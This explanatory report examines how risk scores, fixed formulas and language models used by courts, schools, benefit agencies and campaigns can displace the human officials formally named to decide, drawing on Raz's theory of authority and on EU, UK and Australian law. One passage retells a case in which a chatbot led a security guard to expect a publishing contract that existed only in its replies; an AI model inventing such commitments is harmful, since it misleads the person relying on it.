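# When machine recommendations become decisions: courts, education, public benefits and civic persuasion

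## What the systems do and who is supposed to decide

In Australia, an official called an assessment delegate approves the level of publicly funded home care that an older person will receive. The decision is legally hers, but the only ongoing level of home support she can approve is the one a formula produced. If she thinks that level is too low, she can send the file back to the assessor who did the interview, but she may not raise the level herself under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026).

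Courts, schools, benefit agencies and political campaigns all use software whose output is presented as advice. A judge sees a risk score before setting bail, a teacher gets a report that a student's essay may be machine-written, a caseworker gets a warning of possible fraud, and a voter asks a chatbot which party suits her. A person is formally the decision-maker each time, but that does not show who settled the matter. At a 2026 Senate hearing with Australian health officials, covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock said of the delegates, "they can't change it, but they're the decision maker". Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, answered that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. That is a real job, but a different one from deciding how much care someone needs. The arrangement may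 change, since a parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

In this report, the formal decision-maker is the person or body that law or rules name to decide, such as a judge, an examiner or a benefits officer. Sign-off is the act by which the decision-maker gives an output official force, such as signing an order, entering a mark or clicking "approve". An override is a decision by the decision-maker that departs from the machine's output. An official may have the power to override and never use it, either because the outputs are good or because she never checks them.

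### Formulas, scores and generated text

A fixed formula uses rules written in advance to turn answers into a category. For example, an assessor might give a person zero to three points each for help needed with washing, dressing and walking, with a total of seven or more putting the person in the "high" band. The same answers always give the same band, and anyone who has the rules can check the result by hand. The Australian care tool is of this kind. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes it as a "rules-based algorithm", and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists it is not artificial intelligence. But the formula is not entirely separate from statistics, because the department built it on data from over 22,000 assessments, according to internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability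 and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law.

With a statistical score, the weights come from past cases. Developers collect records of people whose outcome they already know, for instance defendants who did or did not return to court, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate the two groups. In one common and simple version, the calculation for a new person starts with a weighted sum:

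z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each x is a fact about the person, such as age or the number of missed hearings, and each w is a weight the procedure found. A second step, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If the score is well calibrated, a value of 0.3 means about three in ten people with that score went on to have the outcome, but the score does not distinguish them from the rest.

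Someone must also choose the score above which the screen shows "high risk". That choice depends on how bad one thinks it is to detain a person needlessly compared with releasing a person who then does harm, so past data cannot settle it. The category the judge sees therefore reflects a policy judgement, usually made by someone other than the judge.

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, has used a cruder version of the statistical score. According to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, its software predicted a "typical support package" for each participant from age, disability and level of function, using the average needs of people in the same categories.

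Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and the model uses these predictions to produce text piece by piece. The same request can yield different answers on different days, and a fluent passage can contain invented facts. For an official, the most important difference from a score is that the output can include reasons, so a judge can receive a draft ruling that already contains the explanation she would otherwise have to write herself.

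Typical outputs in the four settings look like this:

| Setting | Fixed formula | Statistical score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | A points total or a recommended range | Estimated chance of re-arrest or of a missed hearing | A draft ruling or a summary of the file |
| Education | A weighted grade, or a pass or fail at a cut-off | A predicted mark, or a flag for likely misconduct | A mark for an essay, with comments |
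| Public benefits | A support level or a calculated debt | A fraud flag or a predicted package of support | A draft decision letter or a summary of a claim |
| Civic persuasion | A percentage match between a voter's answers and each party's positions | An estimate of who will vote, or whom a message might move | A campaign message, or an answer to "whom should I vote for?" |

In these cases, more sophisticated systems do not necessarily have more authority. Staff can discard a language model's draft, yet be bound by a calculation that a clerk could do on paper. Assessors could override the Australian care tool during its trials but lost that power on 1 November 2025, The Medical Republic reports. The important change was to the rules for using the tool, which remained a rules-based formula.

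### From data entry to challenge

Cases in courts, schools and benefit agencies go through the same steps. Someone enters data, the system produces an output, a person signs off on it, the result takes effect, and whoever it affects may challenge it. Control can pass to the system at any of these steps, and the formal decision-maker is present at only one or two.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system's designers define what the decision is about by turning need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. The paper is conceptual and offers no court or benefits cases, but its argument can be applied to courts. A judge who must consider whether a defendant is dangerous may receive an estimate of the chance of re-arrest, which is a different thing because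 re-arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what the defendant does. Formally, a legislature or an agency chooses such substitute measures, but in practice the supplier often does. The official who later signs the decision seldom had any part in that choice.

Whoever fills in the form is responsible for data entry, whether that is an assessor, a court clerk, a teacher or sometimes the claimant. This person can influence the result more than the official who signs, but only through the boxes the form provides. Atkinson told the Senate that the Australian care algorithm does not use assessors' free-text notes, which inform the later support plan. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) quotes the minister, Sam Rae, defending the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) on the ground that "it relies on assessors documenting their advice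 in the IAT first". Rae meant this as reassurance, but read literally, it describes a human advising a formula that then gives the answer, which is the reverse of how such tools are usually described.

When a system's output appears, it is formally only information and nobody has made a decision, but the way it is presented can make it more than that. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation that supplies information from automation that issues directives, a distinction taken from older research on aircraft and remote-controlled machines. A judge shown a list of three missed hearings still has to draw a conclusion, while one shown the word "detain" has to accept or resist a conclusion already drawn. Timing also matters, because an official who sees the output before writing down her own view may never form a separate view to compare with it. Systems also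 differ in whether they wait for the official's instruction or proceed unless she stops them.

Law and institutional rules place the formal decision-maker at sign-off, but that role varies even within Australian benefits. Under Robodebt, a scheme that compared the income people had declared with averages from tax records, the government sent debt notices with no human involvement, and therefore no sign-off, in individual cases. In home care, a delegate signs but cannot alter the ongoing level. In the disability scheme, according to iTnews, a delegate had to sign each plan, and staff could change the amount by modifying the predicted package where it did not fit the person.

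The rules that give officials legal power to change a result don't show whether they can use it well in practice. A caseworker with a hundred files to review in one afternoon may be allowed to depart from the system's output but have no time to find out when she should. If she has to write a justification to depart from it but only has to click to agree, she has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the merits of the case. A judge may see a score without the facts behind it.

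Wilson and colleagues argue that the usual phrase for these arrangements, "human in the loop", hides what one needs to know. In control engineering, information flows from sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the machinery. But a colleague who is "kept in the loop" only hears what is going on, and nobody expects her to act. Calling a benefits officer a human in the loop can therefore suggest that she controls a decision when she is only told about it. Wilson and colleagues would ask instead who is involved and at what point, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. They present no field data, so they cannot show how often the phrase misleads, but their questions are still better than asking whether a human was present.

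After someone signs off on a recommendation, the person it concerns may be detained, fail a course, get fewer hours of help or be told to repay money. Often a different body carries out the decision, and it may treat the signed result as settled. The effect can also come before the decision. If an agency suspends payments when a fraud flag appears and investigates afterwards, the claimant loses the money before the formal decision-maker has looked at anything. Even if the eventual decision is careful and made entirely by a person, the claimant may already have paid the rent late. A student is similarly affected early if a university withholds a mark while it looks into a misconduct flag.

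A challenge brings in a new formal decision-maker, such as an appeal court, a tribunal, an internal reviewer or an academic panel. How much control this returns to people depends on what the reviewer may do and whether the challenge reaches a ruling. A reviewer who can hear the case afresh may reach a different result on the same data, but one who can only check that the clerk entered the answers correctly will reproduce the output whenever the data are right. In Australian home care, the department had closed 606 requests for review by early June 2026, according to the Aged Care Guide. Reviewers changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92. Another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing, so more than half of the closed requests ended without a ruling on the merits. (The reported outcomes do not account for all 606, but the missing ones are too few to change this.) People who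 ask for a review are likely to be those with the strongest complaints, so the figures cannot give an error rate for the tool. They also do not separate cases in which a reviewer corrected the answers from cases in which a reviewer departed from the formula.

### Persuasion, where no official rules on anyone

Civic persuasion does not fit this chain well. When a campaign sends a citizen a message, or when she asks a chatbot about a ballot measure, no official makes a decision about her. The decisions at stake are what each citizen is told and what she concludes.

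Campaign staff, like the benefits officer, are formally responsible for the decision, in this case which voters receive a message and what it says. They may use a statistical score to pick the voters and a language model to write a version for each. When a campaign sends many thousands of messages, it is unlikely that anyone reads each one before it goes out. Control over the wording can then pass to the system when staff approve a whole batch at once.

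Civic persuasion differs from the other settings because the citizen is both the person affected and the one who decides, and she doesn't have to give anyone her reasons. There is no file in which an investigator could compare the system's output with her decision. She also has little to appeal, and although she can change her mind, she can't change a vote she has already cast. Text can also reach people without passing through an official who might have caught an error. Ji retells a case from outside politics in which a security guard in Guangdong exchanged messages with a chatbot for months and came to expect a 100,000-yuan publishing contract that existed only in the chatbot's replies. He prepared for a signing meeting that never took place.

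Voters have always taken their views from friends, newspapers and parties, and a voter who changes her mind after reading a good argument has exercised her judgement, so influence alone cannot be the objection to machine persuasion. A benefits officer can fail in a legal duty to decide, but a citizen has no comparable duty to work out her politics alone, which makes it harder to say what she would have lost by following a machine.

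All four settings raise the question of what must be true for the human to be the one who decided. A signature is not enough, since the Australian delegate signs, but the human doesn't have to disagree with the output either. A judge who studies the file and reaches the result the score indicated has still decided. The conditions must concern what the person was allowed to do, what she knew, and what she would have done had the output been different. The last is hard to check because a case file records one output and one decision, not what the same official would have decided given a different output.

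## Advice and authority: what separates them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of the difference between advice and authority in *The Authority of Law* (1979) and *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a benefits officer is deciding whether to ask a claimant for more payslips, and a colleague says she would ask. The officer weighs this advice along with the delay to the claimant and her own doubts about the claim, and she may still decide not to ask. If her manager instructs her to ask, she does so because she was told to, without weighing the instruction along with those other considerations.

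Raz called a reason like the manager's instruction pre-emptive because it replaces other reasons instead of adding to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that such a reason combines a reason to do something with a second-order reason not to act on one's own reasons for or against it. It is also content-independent, so the officer would have had just as much reason to comply if the manager had told her not to ask. But it need not exclude every other reason. A manager's order may exclude an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous.

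Someone can follow an instruction of this kind and still think it mistaken. The officer may keep believing that the payslips are pointless and argue for a change of practice, so long as she doesn't act on that belief in the case. An official may therefore have strong opinions about a file and still be under someone else's authority when she signs it.

### Raz's three theses

Raz's dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. If two neighbours ask an arbitrator who must pay for a broken fence, she should look at who broke it and what the neighbours had agreed, since those facts already determine what each owes the other. If she decided by whose garden was nicer, she would be ignoring the reasons that apply to them.

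The pre-emption thesis, as Himma (2007) summarises it in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, holds that authoritative directives purport to replace a person's own judgement about what to do. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the cost of a ticket. Raz defends the thesis by arguing that a directive already reflects the reasons behind it, so anyone who weighs both counts the same reasons twice. Risk scores raise the same problem. If a score includes two missed hearings and the judge gives those hearings extra weight because she sees them in the file, she has counted them twice. She can't correct for this unless she knows what went into the score.

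According to the normal justification thesis, an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to act more in line with the reasons that apply to them by accepting its directives than by working things out themselves. If walkers are more likely to avoid avalanches by obeying a ranger's order to stay off a mountain path than by judging the snow themselves, the order should bind them. Raz added an independence condition, quoted by McBride, which requires that the matter be one where conforming to reason is better than deciding for oneself. For example, a woman could have good reason to choose her own husband even if a matchmaker might choose better than most women would.

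Officials may already treat a machine as though it had passed these tests, whether or not any machine could. Philosophers distinguish legitimate authority from de facto authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule. Officials may follow software without believing it has any such right. A caseworker, for example, may think a formula is foolish but apply it because her software gives her no other option.

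Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that directives create pre-emptive reasons, but says they do so because the person under authority is accountable for complying. The benefits officer is accountable to her manager for following instructions, but she is not accountable to a scoring program. If Darwall is right, the program has no practical authority, and whoever in the agency requires staff to follow it has authority over them. That fits Australian home care, where the department's rules require the delegate to accept the formula's result. It fits less well when a judge always decides her cases by a risk score although nobody requires her to. An account of displaced authority should therefore describe how the official lost control of the decision, and leave open whether anyone else gained authority in Raz's or Darwall's sense.

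### What to do and what to believe

A practical authority gives people reasons to act, while a theoretical or epistemic authority gives them reasons to believe something. Machine outputs can have one kind of authority without the other. A teacher may enter the mark a program produced because her school requires it, although she believes the essay deserved better. A caseworker may believe a fraud score and still refuse to suspend payments because the family would have nothing to live on. A judge who accepts a score's estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing must still decide whether that chance justifies detaining him.

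The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other relevant reasons. The person still remembers those other reasons, but they no longer support her belief. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that an authority's belief pre-empts other reasons in this way but argues that practical and epistemic authority differ too much for Raz's justification thesis to apply to belief. One plausible difference is that a person can obey an order she thinks silly but can't believe a claim just because someone orders her to.

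The main argument for replacing one's own reasons, the track-record argument, comes from Raz. Imagine that a caseworker and a program each judge whether 100 claimants are eligible. Both are right about 60 claimants, only the program is right about 20, only the caseworker is right about 10, and both are wrong about 10. The program therefore gets 80 right and the caseworker 70. Now let the caseworker give way in a fraction d of their disagreements, with no idea which ones she should give way on. The expected number of correct decisions is

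60 + 20d + 10(1 − d) = 70 + 10d

If she defers to the program half the time, she gets 75 right. She matches the program's 80 only if she always defers, so on average, keeping to her own judgment makes her results worse.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, makes two replies to Zagzebski that matter for officials. One is that people can gain the accuracy of following an authority without replacing their own reasons with its word. Zagzebski had cited experiments in which a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and the subject must predict the next colour. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green on only 75 per cent of trials, which would make them right about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Lackey points out that people would do as well as the rats if they kept their own reasons but let the authority's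 word outweigh them every time.

Her other reply is that a person can sometimes be right more often than the authority by following it except when she has strong grounds to think it wrong. Suppose the caseworker catches five of the ten errors that only the program makes, and wrongly departs from it in two of the twenty cases where only the program is right. She then gets 60 + 18 + 5 = 83 right, which is better than either alone. If she catches only two of those errors and wrongly departs five times, she gets 77, and she would have done better to defer. Raz's argument explicitly assumes, in the passage Lackey quotes, that no other relevant information is available. Whether an official should depart from the program's recommendation thus depends largely on whether she can tell its errors from her own, which can't be determined by philosophy alone.

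Zagzebski allows that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can see the prescription is absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows, and these are the reasons she was supposed to have set aside. Lackey's objection seems right, and it means that even strong deference requires people to keep using some of their own knowledge.

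Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers and weigh their word alongside other evidence. Jurors hear experts from both sides before reaching a verdict, and they would be largely unnecessary if an expert's word replaced their own reasons. She also thinks that an expert should be able to answer questions. In her example, an oncologist, Matilda, relies on a competent colleague's word to tell a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, without having seen the test results herself. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda can't explain it or respond if the patient challenges it. A judge who reads out a risk category without knowing what produced it is similarly unable to explain it to a defendant who asks why.

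Weighing everything isn't always right either, because it risks double counting. Lackey had argued earlier, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, that people should not adopt a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own with them. Her most useful point for the study of official decisions is that a reason that always outweighs the others leads to the same decisions as one that replaces them. If an agency tells staff to "consider" a score among other factors, but no other factor could ever prevail, the score has the same effect as an order.

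### AI systems as epistemic authorities

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities because they are more reliable than their users in a particular field, but rejects the view that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons. A system with an excellent record may lead users to assume that it has already accounted for whatever they know. It can also be wrong without the hesitation or bad reasoning that often reveals a human expert's mistakes. Many systems return only a verdict, so a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it.

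Lange treats an output as one contributing reason. The user defers by default, but should withhold or reconsider her deference when the question falls outside the field in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Although Lange presents this as a weighing view, the rule works more like pre-emption with exceptions. A caseworker whose doubts rest only on facts the system has already used would have to drop them. That may be sensible, given the risk of double counting, but she can apply the rule only if she knows which facts the system used. If her screen shows only "high risk", she can't tell whether the system has already taken her reasons into account.

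Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard, and warns that a specialist who always defers may become "a passive conduit for algorithmic decisions" and lose the skill to check them. Lange argues from principle and gives no data on how often this happens.

Others dispute whether machines can be called experts at all. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar criticism from the philosopher Boisseau by arguing that the comparison with human experts only has to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. This dispute matters more for what users should believe than for who decides. People accept a thermometer's reading as final without thinking it an expert, so a machine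 can decide an official's cases whether or not it has expertise.

### A working definition of displaced authority

An official might lose control of a decision to a machine in several senses. The machine's output may determine the outcome, she may be unable or unwilling to change it, or she may never form her own view.

The lack of a view is the easiest of these to rule out, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have made the decision. An Australian delegate may think a client needs more care, but the formula still determines the level. A judge who grants whatever the prosecutor requests may have no view, but if she never opened the risk report, no machine made the decision for her. The lack of a view is still good evidence that something other than the official's judgement settled the case.

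A score can amount to a decision even when the judge has full legal power to depart from it, because the judge may have resolved never to do so. A judge's inability to change the result also doesn't show that the score decided it. If a statute requires release for a certain minor offence, the judge can't detain the defendant whatever the score is, because the legislature has already settled the matter.

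A judge may be unwilling to change a result because she has read the file and thinks the result is correct, or because she follows every score. Judges with these different reasons may make identical decisions today, but their decisions would differ if the file contained something the score had missed.

The remaining idea is that the output fixes the outcome, which requires more than a match between them. An official who approves every application will match every favourable output without reading any of them. Let Y(o, e) be the outcome when the machine's output is o and the other evidence before the official is e. The output fixes the outcome if changing o alone changes Y and changing e alone does not. In advisory use, realistic changes in e can change Y, and changes in o may too.

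The working definition is then as follows. A formal decision-maker has displaced authority over a question when three things are true:

- the rules give that question to her;
- a different output would have led to a different outcome in the same case;
- no evidence she could realistically have met would have led her to depart from the output, whether because she lacked the power or because she would not have used it.

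All three conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient. Either a lack of power or an unwillingness to use it meets the last condition, so neither is necessary by itself.

The word "realistically" is there because of cases like the 4,000 pills. Almost any caseworker would stop a payment of four million dollars to one household. But if she would approve every error of four hundred dollars, even when a bank statement in the file contradicts the calculation, she isn't the one deciding ordinary cases. The boundary between advice and authority is a matter of degree, since an official might depart from the output for only one rare kind of evidence.

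### Testing the definition

A judge might think through 500 cases and agree with the risk score in every one. If she would have released a particular defendant even if the score had been high, she decided that case herself, and her record of agreement doesn't count against her. But if she read the score before the file, her sincere report that she made up her own mind isn't enough to show that she did.

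Another judge opens a sealed envelope in each case and signs the order inside without reading the file. Suppose that every order happens to be right. She has displaced authority all the same, because nothing in a defendant's file could have altered what she signed. She might answer that she did decide, once, when she chose to trust the envelopes. That is true of the policy, and if the envelopes came from a source with an excellent record, Raz's normal justification thesis might even support it. But the rules gave her each defendant's case, and she decided none of them. Displacement is therefore a description of who settled the matter, which leaves open whether the arrangement was a bad one. (The definition covers machines, but the envelope shows that a person or a piece of paper could play the same part.)

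Whether a speed camera advises an officer or decides for her depends on what the rules require her to judge. Suppose the camera records 70 in a 50 zone, and the officer who issues the fine would never change that number. If her only job is to check that the number plate matches and the device has a valid calibration certificate, the camera has taken over none of it. If the rules also require her to consider emergencies, and she sends every fine without looking for one, she is relying on the reading to settle something the camera can't measure. The camera at least measures the quantity named in the law, unlike a re-arrest score used to judge dangerousness.

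Goal-line technology in football signals to the referee when the whole ball has crossed the line. If the rules leave that question to her, but she would follow the signal even when she saw otherwise, she has handed authority over that question to the device. She still decides whether an attacker committed a foul before the ball went in. Because a person can hand over authority on one question and keep it on another, it makes little sense to ask whether a system "makes the decision" as a whole. Few people would object to the referee's loss of authority here, since the question has a definite answer and the device is used because it is more accurate than she is.

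Finally, a patient may defer almost completely to a trusted doctor about what illness she has and still decide for herself what to do about it. She can refuse an operation, for example, because she would rather spend the summer at home. If she would sign any form the doctor put in front of her, she would be much like the judge with the envelopes. But she is freer than the judge to give her decision away, because it mainly concerns her own life, while the judge's decision concerns someone else's liberty.

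### Delegation, influence and automation

Delegation openly moves a question from one decision-maker to another. If Australian law let the formula set the level of home care without an official's approval, anyone unhappy with a result would know to blame the formula and the people who wrote it. Displacement leaves the official's name on a result she did not decide. An official may also delegate part of her work informally. For instance, she might let a program sort simple claims while she checks samples, and take the task back if the program makes mistakes. She then keeps control of the policy, but the law determines whether she may hand over the individual cases.

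People can still decide for themselves when a recommendation changes their decision. A judge who would otherwise have released a defendant may see a high risk score, look again at his missed hearings, and detain him. The decision is still hers if a hospital record explaining the missed hearings would have led her to release him after all. Advice that could never change a decision would be useless, so a changed outcome doesn't show that the recommendation replaced the person deciding.

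In full automation, no person takes part in the decision, as when Robodebt issued its notices. Displacement is harder to see from outside because the person is still there. A claimant who receives a letter signed by a benefits officer has reason to think that someone weighed her circumstances, and she may use her one phone call to explain them to an officer who can't act on them.

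## When the law treats an output as a decision

A claimant who suspects that nobody read her file before her benefit was refused has to base her complaint on a legal rule, and these rules differ between countries. Depending on the rule, a court may ask how the output affected her, how the official handled the file, what the official was thinking, or how a supplier designed the software.

Ruth is a hypothetical caseworker at a benefits agency. A program uses a statistical score to recommend paying, reducing or stopping each claim, and Ruth signs 200 recommendations a day at 20 seconds each, about 67 minutes in total. She has the legal power to change any of them and does so about once a day. At 240 words a minute, she can read 80 words in 20 seconds, which is enough for the program's summary but not for a 300-word letter in which a claimant explains why he missed an appointment. She could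 be working in any of the countries whose laws are discussed below.

### A score that counts as the decision

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If "solely" is read literally, an agency could escape the rule by having someone sign each result.

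In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a company to argue that its score is not a decision because someone else acts on it. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions.

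The judges divided Article 22(1) into three conditions: a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. For the third condition, they relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". They concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that it "plays a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

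The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score to OQ, and the bank generally could not explain it because it would not know it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

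The judges accepted the German court's description of how bank staff handled low scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, and did not examine the matter themselves. A careful lender who read every file might also refuse almost everyone with a very low score, because people with such scores often can't repay. The "almost all cases" finding can therefore cover scores that only advised the lender as well as scores that replaced the lender's judgment. That is easier to accept in data-protection law than it would be elsewhere, because a mistake means a company must justify and explain a score it could otherwise have kept to itself.

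Ruth follows 199 of every 200 recommendations, so the program seems to play a determining role in her cases. However, the Court tied its reasoning in SCHUFA to cases with three parties, where one organisation scores a person and another acts on the score. If Ruth's agency runs the program itself, it holds both the score and the file, and a court would have to decide whether her signature stops the decision from being "solely" automated, which the Court did not settle in SCHUFA. A claimant would have a stronger case if an outside supplier calculated the scores, although the agency might still point to a law that authorises automated decisions.

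Regulators have an easier case when no person signs off on the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million over a process that automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed.

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A company can't satisfy this by sending a complicated formula or a description of every computing step. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that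 claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's.

One of Ruth's claimants might learn in this way that the program would have recommended payment if it had recorded two fewer missed appointments. He still wouldn't know whether Ruth would have changed anything after reading his letter about those appointments, because the explanation covers only the program. The right is also certain only when Article 22 applies, so an agency that persuades a court that Ruth, not the program, makes the decision may owe the claimant less information about the program.

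### Human involvement in UK law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles apply only to decisions taken on or after 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A parallel provision for police and other law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same wording on human involvement but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

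The change also made automation easier to justify. Inside Privacy quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

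The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what makes human involvement meaningful. A reviewer should consider each affected person's case before the decision takes effect, while she can still influence it. She should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the result. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some cases unreviewed, and designing the system or entering the data isn't enough either.

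These criteria come from draft guidance. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due that summer. The draft had apparently not become final by 13 November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Mondaq expected a statutory code in 2027, and courts would have to take that code into account.

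Ruth has the authority the ICO asks for, but she can't consider the facts behind a score in 20 seconds. If she chose ten files a day and read them properly, those ten decisions would involve a human under the ICO's approach, and the other 190 would be automated. Her agency could keep her working at that speed if it admitted that those decisions were automated and provided the safeguards. If the program used health data, as it might for a disability benefit, the agency would normally also need a law requiring or authorising the decision and a recognised ground of substantial public interest.

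The draft is less clear about fixed formulas. The ICO considers that a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a rule a person has set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. Yet the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says the law can cover simple systems. A points formula for home care both evaluates someone's needs and applies thresholds that officials wrote. An agency could argue that officials made the decision when they wrote the thresholds. If a court agreed, a person with an unusual disability would lose these protections because of a choice officials made before they knew about her case.

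### Deciding by not looking

The ICO found a good example of displaced authority in recruitment. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported hiring managers, because a manager could see every candidate's score and chose who went through. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers focused on top scorers and either rubber-stamped the results for the rest or took no action on them.

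The ICO illustrates this with a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. It accepts that a successful candidate in the same process may have had a proper human decision.

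Suppose the software marks 20 of 100 candidates green and 80 red, and the manager studies the greens and rejects half of them. She has disagreed with the software ten times, which makes her look independent. But she never read what the 80 red candidates wrote, so it could not have helped them. An employer who checked only whether she sometimes disagreed with the software would miss this.

The regulator did not publish how often managers behaved this way, and volunteers may differ from other employers. It did cite a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. The same problem could easily arise in benefits. If Ruth reads the claims the program recommends paying and signs the refusals unread, she will catch some overpayments but none of the mistaken refusals.

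### Whether a decision needs a thought

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer handling the request typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed money, paid on time, and then learned that the tax office still wanted most of the interest.

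In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges ruled against the taxpayer. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the tax office's letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and the letter therefore did not convey a decision.

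Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. An authorised officer had dealt with the request and sent a letter that looked like the outcome. In Kerr's view, the tax office should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to the officer's state of mind. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

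The majority thought the problem was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this, and he seems right, since any agency that generates letters from templates or language models can send out words that no official has considered. The majority's rule also puts the risk on the recipient, which is odd because the tax office chose the template and could have checked the letter, while Pintarich and his bank had only the letter to go on. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but saw their task as finding out whether anyone had made the decision.

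Ruth does reach a conclusion of a sort, in that she agrees with the program. The majority didn't settle how much thought is enough, but they relied on the trial judge's finding that the officer had not turned his attention to the application and the reasons given for it. Ruth can't give that attention to a letter she has no time to read. If a court applied the majority's reasoning strictly, a man whose benefit she stopped could argue that nobody had decided to stop it, and the agency could use the same argument to disown a payment she had approved. Kerr's approach would treat each signed letter as at least a purported decision, which both sides could rely on until a court set it aside.

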